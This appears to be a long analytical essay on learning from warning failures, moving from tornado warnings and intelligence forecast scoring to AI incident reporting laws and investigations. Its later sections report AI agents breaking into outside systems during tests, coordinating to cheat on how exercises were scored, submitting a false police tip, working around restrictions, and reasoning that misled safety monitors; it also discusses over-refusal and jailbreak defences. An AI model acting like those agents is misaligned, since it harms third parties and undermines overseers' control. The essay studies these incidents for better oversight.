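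Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* that the service met its false alarm target in nine of the twelve years from 2011 to 2022 but consistently fell short on detection. Detection figures in *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a public dataset from the service's parent agency, NOAA, include 57, 58, 61, 63 and 64 per cent. Some false alarms may be hits, because a tornado that crosses empty land can leave no damage to survey.

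Forecasters who miss fewer events tend to issue more false alarms. When the National Weather Service missed its false alarm target in 2005, NOAA explained that with the existing technology, higher detection brought a higher false alarm ratio. It added that emergency managers and journalists had called more false alarms "tolerable" in return for better detection and earlier warnings. The service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) gives a detection rate of 79 per cent and a false alarm ratio of 76 per cent for 2003. Both fell in 2004, to 75 and 74 per cent. In 2005 the false alarm ratio rose to 77 per cent with no gain in detection, so the two do not always move together. Warnings then covered whole counties, so these figures are not comparable with later ones.

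In May 2011 a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri. Forecasters had warned of it, but the service's own review found that many residents did not shelter at once, partly because they had heard the sirens so often before. Detection declined over the following years, even though a disaster might be expected to prompt more warnings. Warnings also came later, and the false alarm ratio fell slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings to avoid false alarms.

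A higher threshold would produce this pattern. If forecasters had simply become less skilful, we would expect more false alarms at the same level of detection.

A complete record can still mislead if the measure is badly chosen. In December 2022 the National Weather Service issued a warning seven minutes into a 16-minute tornado in northern Texas. Its public definition implied a lead time of zero, but the official figure was 2.65 minutes because the service averages over all segments of the tornado's path, including those the tornado reached after the warning. Averages also hide differences in severity. Weaker tornadoes make up 97 per cent of the total, and the service met its lead-time target for the most destructive ones in years when it missed the target overall.

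People still notice the misses most. In October 2026 meteorologists publicly criticised the National Weather Service after storms in the American Southwest, including an apparent tornado in New Mexico that had no warning. *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard, 2026) used the evaluation to argue that the trouble had begun long before the recent staff cuts. Gerard, a former NOAA meteorologist, could judge a few conspicuous failures against a record of more than a decade, whereas critics of an intelligence agency have no such record after a surprise attack.

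### Scoring Canadian intelligence forecasts

One intelligence unit has come close to keeping such a record. From 2005, analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, though the finished reports did not include the numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared these forecasts with what happened.

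They classified 3,881 judgments from almost seven years of reports by 15 analysts. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. The rest were explanations of events or conditional forecasts. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities to 1,943 of the unconditional forecasts. Two experts from outside the division then determined the outcomes, and agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts they both assessed. After Mandel and Barnes removed forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, 1,514 remained.

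In 94 per cent of cases, the forecast was above 50 per cent for an event that happened or below 50 per cent for one that did not. Given a random pair of one event that happened and one that did not, the analysts would have assigned the higher probability to the event that happened about 94 times in 100, counting each tie as half.

Mandel and Barnes also used the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The forecasts' average score was 0.074. Someone who knew only how often the events happened and gave that figure every time would have scored 0.240.

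The analysts were underconfident, meaning that their forecasts were closer to 50 per cent than their knowledge justified. Events they called 75 per cent likely, for example, tended to happen more often than that. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 12.7 percentage points on average. They were more underconfident in difficult forecasts and in those that mattered more to policymakers.

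A post-mortem on a single surprise would probably never detect underconfidence. Reviewers see that analysts were too sure of the wrong answer and advise them to be more careful. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that general warnings against overconfidence push analysts into the opposite error. The Canadian analysts may have become cautious for this reason, though the study of them did not test why.

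Mandel and Barnes tried a simple correction, which changed 75 per cent to 90 and 90 to 100, with similar changes below 50. This reduced the average discrepancy from 12.7 points to 4.6. They chose and tested the correction on the same 1,514 forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They advise other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts. Turning 90 per cent into certainty would also be dangerous for warnings of attack, even if it improved the average.

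This good record may not apply to surprise attacks, because the forecast events were common, with either about 40 or about 60 per cent of them happening. In the worked example, where attacks follow 2 per cent of situations, an office that always gave attack a probability of zero would miss every attack but still have a Brier score of 0.020, much better than the Canadians' score. The analysts who use X sensibly would score 0.019, hardly any better than that office.

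Including the excluded forecasts raises the average score only modestly. When Mandel and Barnes gave partial scores to the ambiguous outcomes, the average rose to 0.090. In a separate check, they treated forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent, and it rose to 0.097. But these records come from only one division of one agency, and an agency that agrees to be scored may be better at forecasting than most.

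Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, review about a decade of research on Canadian forecasts and again report high accuracy and significant underconfidence, whether or not the analysts had used numbers. In new analyses, they find that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of words such as "likely". They note that most intelligence organisations still do not track their accuracy.

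Forecasting tournaments provide more evidence, though mostly from volunteers. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, and those who had trained in probabilistic reasoning or worked in teams did better. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences between forecasters, which an inquiry into a single attack could not have shown.

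### Foiled plots and successful attacks

Scores show how often analysts were right, but not why they were right in some cases and wrong in others. Finding out requires comparing hits with misses in detail, as Shryock wanted the American agencies to do. The political scientist Erik Dahl did this for terrorism. In *The Plots That Failed* (2011) he examined 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets, and in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) he compared well-known failures with successes.

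Dahl found that general warnings had been available before successes and failures alike. Agencies succeeded when they also had precise information about a particular plot or attack and leaders who were willing to act on it. Plots inside the United States usually failed because of police work, informants and tips from the public. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 instead criticised a failure of imagination, and much commentary blamed analysts for not "connecting the dots". Both complaints suggest that agencies need broader strategic thinking.

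In June 1993, for example, the FBI arrested a group that was preparing to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels in New York. An informant, Emad Salem, had joined the group and recorded its members. The FBI had dropped Salem as a source the year before, and some people from the same circle then bombed the World Trade Center in February 1993. After that attack, officials were more willing to use him again. Salem did much more to stop the June plot than better imagination about terrorism in general would have done.

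Dahl makes the same comparison between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would attack, and Admiral Nimitz believed them and set an ambush. Washington had expected war with Japan on both occasions, so this general expectation cannot explain why the results differed.

This weakens a conclusion often drawn from studying only failures, that general warnings would have been enough if leaders had listened. It also limits Betts's pessimism, since leaders do act on some warnings. But a historian who knows that Nimitz acted will naturally call him receptive, and may call another leader unreceptive because he did not act. So receptivity explains little unless there is evidence of it from before the decision.

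The sample also contains only real plots and attacks, so it can show how hits differ from misses, but not how many precise warnings were false. In October 2005 New York put extra police on its subway after an unusually specific tip about a bomb plot that investigators could not substantiate. To set a threshold for acting on precise tips, an agency would need to count tips like that one too. The known plots may also overrepresent incompetent plotters, who are easier to catch, and cases that officials were happy to publicise.

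### Near misses

Some plots fail through luck. American intelligence missed the man who tried to bomb a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, but his bomb burned without exploding and nearly everyone on board was unharmed. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and people often treat near misses as evidence that their precautions are working.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including NASA staff and students, read about a manager running an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. This is outcome bias, because only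 chance separated the lucky manager from the unlucky one.

In another experiment, participants steering an imaginary Mars rover decided whether to drive through bad weather. All received the same estimate of the risk, but those who also knew that earlier drives through such weather had ended safely were more willing to drive. Although a few safe drives are some evidence of safety, these participants already had an estimate of the risk and seem to have given the lucky escapes too much weight.

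A near miss can also have the opposite effect. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions if a past storm was described only as having spared them, but more if the description emphasised how close the harm had come. The Detroit bomb was the second kind of near miss. Passengers saw the flames, and both the White House and a Senate committee investigated. A plot that collapsed quietly because the plotters quarrelled might reveal just as much about the agencies' weaknesses and get no review.

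Aviation has a system for collecting near misses that would otherwise go unnoticed. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had told its own pilots about the incident but not pilots at other airlines.

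The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report hazards to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

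The system has collected more than two million reports, but the number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is. People report what they notice, what they think important and what they want protection for. If reports of a particular error double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or they may just be reporting it more because they heard a talk about it. NASA warns against using the reports to infer how often a problem occurs.

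Automatically collected data can fill part of this gap. Many airlines analyse recordings from routine flights, so they can find unsafe approaches even when pilots don't report them, and compare them with safe ones. An intelligence agency could similarly save, automatically, the reports that reached an analyst and the drafts the analyst wrote.

Collecting data on near misses does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, the aircraft were much closer. The data existed before the accident, but investigators publicized the pattern only afterward.

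### Obstacles in intelligence

Intelligence warnings are harder to score than tornado warnings because it can be unclear whether the predicted event occurred, and because the warning itself can change what happens.

Intelligence forecasts are often worded too vaguely to score. In a 1951 estimate, American analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Writing down a number and a deadline solves most of this problem, but the event must also be described precisely. In the Canadian study, analysts had put numbers on 84 per cent of their unconditional forecasts, but about a fifth of those still described the event too loosely for a clear verdict.

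Even when warnings include numerical probabilities, attacks are too rare for an agency to test those probabilities quickly. Suppose an agency issues 20 warnings, each giving a 5 per cent chance of attack, and no attack follows. This would happen 36 per cent of the time if the 5 per cent estimate was right, and 82 per cent of the time if the true chance was 1 per cent. The record therefore raises the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one by a factor of only about 2.3. After 100 warnings without an attack, the factor would be about 62, but few agencies issue 100 comparable warnings in a generation. Agencies can learn faster by also forecasting more common events, such as mobilisations or the end of an exercise, though skill at predicting these may not carry over to war.

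An agency can keep scores in secret, though outsiders cannot check them. Canada's analysts kept their numbers inside the government, and researchers published the results with sensitive details removed. Fear of what the scores would reveal may be a harder problem than secrecy. Mandel and Barnes list that fear among the reasons agencies do not keep scores.

Self-negating warnings, which prompt action that prevents the predicted event, remain hard to score. MITRE, an American research organisation, quotes an analyst who thought that unfulfilled forecasts make accuracy impossible to measure. An agency can record two probabilities, one if the government responds and one if it does not, but events will test only one of them. Recording both would at least stop the agency from inventing a claim afterwards that its warning prevented the event. The problem is smaller for forecasts that are unlikely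 to influence events, probably including many Canadian forecasts about the Middle East.

Scoring also tempts people to manipulate their results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, note that managers could raise their average by adding easy forecasts, or excuse errors as "almost right". They mention that managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the dates of shipments and payments to produce those increases. Supporters of scoring reply that rough measures with known faults are much better than none. Someone other than the analysts should probably choose at least some of the questions.

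There is good evidence that agencies can record and score probabilities, but much less that doing so improves their warnings, because the Canadian study had no comparison group that did not use numerical probabilities.

### Random samples and hidden outcomes

Scores cannot show whether an analyst reasoned well or was lucky, so reviewers still have to read files. Choosing those files at random keeps public anger from influencing which cases they learn from. But a simple random sample would be wasteful. If reviewers drew 100 of the 10,000 situations in the worked example, they would expect only two attacks and probably find no misses.

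Reviewers could do better by reading all 40 misses and 40 randomly chosen files from each of the other three outcomes. Each sampled hit would represent four cases, each false alarm 49 and each correct silence 196. With those weights, reviewers could estimate how common any sign was in the whole set. An agency would first need a rule for which quiet situations to list, such as every military exercise above a certain size, and would have to set that rule before knowing what followed.

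The best evidence that random selection changes what reviewers find comes from medicine. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers reviewed about 30,000 randomly selected records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. They identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a malpractice claim. Patients in the sample filed 47 claims in total, so most claims came from patients for whom the reviewers found no negligent injury. A study of the claims alone would have missed nearly all the negligence and included many cases without it. Inquiries into intelligence failures may be similarly unrepresentative, although no one has done the equivalent study.

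The Harvard reviewers knew what had happened to the patients, so random selection did not protect them from hindsight. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney measured the effect of such knowledge in 1991. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed, and changed only whether the injury was described as temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was described as permanent.

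This is strong evidence for hiding outcomes from reviewers who are judging the quality of a decision. Kamin and Rachlinski's planning hearing also supports hiding them, since people who had not heard about the flood were much less likely to demand the precaution. Unlike a warning about hindsight, hiding the outcome does not require reviewers to correct a bias they cannot feel.

Reviewing a file without knowing the outcome would be hard after a famous attack, because any reviewer would recognise the case. Agencies could do it for obscure cases, recent warnings whose deadlines have not passed, and older files with the names changed. Someone who knows the outcome should not choose the documents, because the selection could reveal it. A fixed rule would be safer, such as including everything that reached the analyst in the previous 30 days.

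Reviewers will also disagree. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial introducing a collection of research, describes a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which individual reviewers did not apply American standards for intelligence reports reliably. At least three reviewers had to rate each report before their combined rating was reliable. With three reviewers per file, the 160 files in the sample above would require 480 readings, so an agency would need a permanent staff for the work or a much smaller sample.

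## What triggers a review of an AI incident

AI developers often have the kind of records that an intelligence agency would need to draw a random sample. When they test a model, they usually save a transcript of its instructions, written reasoning and actions, whether or not anything goes wrong. An investigator could compare the runs that ended in trouble with thousands that did not. But someone first has to decide to investigate, and the laws on reporting AI incidents mostly apply only after harm has occurred.

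### What laws and databases collect

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report *serious incidents*. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that escaped from a test and harmed nobody would not qualify.

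This duty already applies to companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A similar duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was due to start that month, but EU legislators moved to postpone those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions near misses, but only as background to a serious incident that the company is already reporting.

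California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds require harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

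New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered some events that caused no harm, such as a model acting on its own initiative, if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's.

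Two public databases collect more cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, accepts any *alleged* harm or near harm involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news reports and lists both incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have.

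| Scheme | Must harm have occurred? | Do near misses count? | Could an unfounded alarm enter? | Does it depend on the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (partly in force) | Yes | No | Yes, if the AI system turns out not to be the cause | No |
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, except for some deception by a model | Only that deception | Yes, since the public can also send reports | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yes, since companies must report quickly | No |
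| AI Incident Database | No | Yes | Yes, since an allegation is enough | Heavily |
| OECD monitor | No | Yes, as hazards | Yes, if the news story is wrong | Almost entirely |

An unfounded report of harm is a different error from a false alarm. The OECD's hazards come closest to including false alarms, because some of them never lead to harm. None of the five schemes records uneventful runs, so their data can't be used to estimate how often the conditions that preceded an incident were harmless.

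### Gaps in the data

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. The count alone doesn't show whether AI systems became more dangerous, because many more people were also using them and journalists were writing about them more.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 of the database's incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, because editors often cannot tell when an incident began or whether many similar harms are one incident or several. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public reports tend to omit what an investigator most needs, such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history, because the material is sensitive.

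Nobody can measure how unrepresentative these databases are without a full list of incidents to compare them with. But individual cases show how reliance on the press delays or distorts entries. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model made by Anthropic sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A database that relied on news stories could not have listed the tip until almost three months after it was sent.

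Early explanations can also be wrong. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor dated 1 September with an AI-generated summary, attributes three break-ins by Claude models to misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic published a new analysis that put much more weight on the models' behaviour.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

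In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

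In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to find out how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat. They realised that the attack was outside their task.

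The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations. The questions did not cover three of METR's other topics: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

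According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a smaller one can establish basic facts sooner. But the investigation's narrow scope left the investigators with a single case and little to compare it with, like Devlin and Jervis in their work on Iran.

The choice of transcripts had the same effect. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for contact with the message board. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their account after each return visit, so the first selection had evidently been too small. To check the final selection, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages and estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

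That is good evidence that they missed few participants. It provides no information about agents that never used the board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. The report suggests, for instance, that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. The creators of the exercises estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into in the required way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets.

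Suppose, conservatively, that there were 20,000 agents and that they received tasks evenly. At least 6,000 would have had an impossible task, but only about 1,200 agents in total joined the board. So at least 4,800 agents had an impossible task and did not join. The impossible tasks may still have raised the risk considerably, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they did. But to find out by how much, investigators would have to compare agents given impossible tasks with agents given possible ones.

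Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent joined in. Comparing them closely with the few that did not might show what made the difference, but the comparison would leave out agents that never found the board.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One cut they noted was some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved. Readers would need such information to judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way.

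### Anthropic's searches of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face also led a rival, Anthropic, to search its own records, Fortune (2026) reports. Among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to outsiders. Nobody had asked for a review when the break-ins happened. As with the *Mayaguez*, an organisation examined its own performance after outside events had made the subject urgent.

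The parallel with intelligence post-mortems weakens when a company searches all its records instead of studying one well-known case. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of which had nothing to do with hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

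A search like this provides a base rate, which Shryock's staff never had. The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those in the first search. But the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted in the total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, about one in five. The other 34 are an obvious comparison group, because the model had the same kind of challenge and access but stayed within bounds.

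Anthropic's explanation of its four incidents also changed as it made more comparisons. In July it described the three it knew about as closer to operational failures. A mistake in the set-up had left internet access open, and Claude's written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

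Some of the new evidence came from restarting the model partway through an incident, sometimes after changing the information it could see. Historians studying the Israeli cabinet have no equivalent method. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

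In another incident, a research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. A reviewer who judged it by the outcome would have praised it. But when researchers restarted the model at various points, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it had probably stopped by luck.

Anthropic also looked for the cause in training. It found the same slanted reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. Anthropic found no single root cause. A review of only the four incidents could have found the reasoning in each one and still blamed training.

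The search was broad, but its purpose was only to find more serious incidents. Anthropic published milder cases separately, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). That report was part of an effort to report on model behaviour more often, and no single disaster prompted it. It describes four categories of examples the company had observed, including sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted and data restrictions that it worked around. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

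Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Readers cannot tell from examples alone how often Claude came across a similar form or restriction and stopped. The false murder tip would be a good case for counting this, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Researchers could take all the runs in which it reached a sensitive form and calculate the share in which it submitted one.

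Other searches have found near misses, most of which the laws would not cover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors found several faults in the test environments used for recent internal evaluations. Models had exploited these faults but had not compromised any outside system.

At least one review was triggered by a gap in protection rather than an injury. Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off in conversations with contractors, and later used a Claude model to check those conversations for harmful content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the system, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor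 chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Unlike most reviews, this one was not prompted by harm, and the random selection was sensible. But to estimate how much misuse the model missed, staff would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

In all these reviews except METR's, the company investigated itself and decided what to publish. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from before or after the incidents. Those transcripts would let METR make the comparisons it could not make at OpenAI.

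### Language models as reviewers

No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so broad searches depend on language models as reviewers. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the records, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The reviewing agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators saw no specific case of deliberate deception by the reviewing agents, but could not rule it out.

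The reviewing agents' most relevant fault was that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which is almost the opposite of hindsight bias. Wijk and colleagues worried that this made their own account too charitable. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested new monitors on its old incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

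Language models can also show hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) tested 20 models for 30 cognitive biases, including this one, and found each bias in at least some models. The tests used invented management decisions, so they are weak evidence about reviews of long incident files, and the models are now old.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a result closer to that of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students could not set aside a known outcome when asked to. Researchers gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told models that already had the answers to respond as if they did not. Their forecasts were still clearly better than those of models without the answers. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem, even when the reasoning never mentioned the later events.

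Neither study tested models as reviewers of AI incidents. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving many copies of a model the same transcript, telling half of them that it ended in a break-in, and comparing their judgments of the earlier steps.

An outcome is also much easier to hide from a model than from a person, because each new copy starts without any memory of the case unless it was in the training data. Anthropic used this when it showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without what had come before. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. This supports the charge that the original's reasoning was slanted better than a reviewer's opinion that the evidence was obvious, because the copies had no information about how the run had ended.

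### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from practices he considers dangerous (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). His office began investigating after the attack (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), so the lawsuit also started from a bad outcome.

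The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has ruled on these allegations.

"Ignored" and "missed" are different charges. If OpenAI employees discussed the escapes in June, their dated messages would be strong evidence of foresight. If the signs were in logs that nobody read until late July, they are more like the scattered remarks about the Shah's health. OpenAI might still be at fault for not reading the logs, but the state would then have to show that reasonable monitoring would have picked out those entries from everything else.

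The state would also need to know how often similar signs led to nothing. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The significance of that number depends on how many of these cases came before July, what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, and how many tests it ran. If dozens of earlier escapes harmed nobody, an escape was probably a weak sign of an attack on another company.

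A weak sign can justify a precaution. A pause of a few days does much less harm than a break-in at another company, so the threshold for pausing the tests may have been low under the *q*/*v* rule. A series of harmless escapes may also have falsely reassured OpenAI's staff, as earlier successes reassured Dillon and Tinsley's participants.

Bonta points out in the complaint that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings, like the CIA director's yearly warnings about terrorism before 2001, show that the company knew of the general danger, but not that anyone expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. Her surprise is only modest evidence for OpenAI, because she had not seen its internal records beforehand. The state might also reply that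 OpenAI only needed to foresee that an agent could get out and harm someone, even if it could not foresee the cooperation.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A fault common to the whole industry is weaker evidence that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it also makes the danger look more foreseeable. Anthropic's experience is similarly ambiguous. Its fourth incident took place in January 2026 but went unnoticed in its records until August, which suggests both that such signs were easy to overlook and that more than one company was not looking for them.

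Some of the charges would hold even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face, and these depend least on hindsight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. A court can check both allegations against documents written before July. The fairest test of the broader claim, that the attack was foreseeable, would resemble Kamin and Rachlinski's planning hearing. Security experts who had not heard of the attack would read what OpenAI's staff knew in late June and say whether they would have let the tests continue, though such experts would be hard to find after so much publicity.

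Bonta's office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed reports. Even a complete list of incidents would leave out the tests in which agents showed the same warning signs and did no harm. The court would also need a sample of those tests to judge how alarming the signs should have looked in June.

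## False alarms about AI systems

False alarms about AI include blocking a harmless request, adding protections that a model turns out not to need, and withholding a model that would have done no harm. Companies routinely count wrongly blocked requests, but unneeded protections and needless delays are much harder to identify, for some of the same reasons that a warning of war is hard to judge.

### Measuring over-refusal

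Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and helping with one is a miss. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more questions like this.

To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model a list of harmless prompts and count the refusals, often using a second model as judge. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tells the judge that each prompt is harmless and has it decide only whether the refusal was unwarranted. The test therefore relies on whoever compiled the list to decide what is harmless, and if they were wrong about a prompt, a sensible refusal is counted as an error.

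A model's measured rate of over-refusal can vary greatly with the choice of prompts, so the rate means little without the list of prompts used. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests two simple defences against *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. With either defence, a model refused fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, it refused 12.2 per cent with no defence, 20.6 per cent with one defence and 28.3 per cent with the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that results also depend heavily on the judge and on where people use the model.

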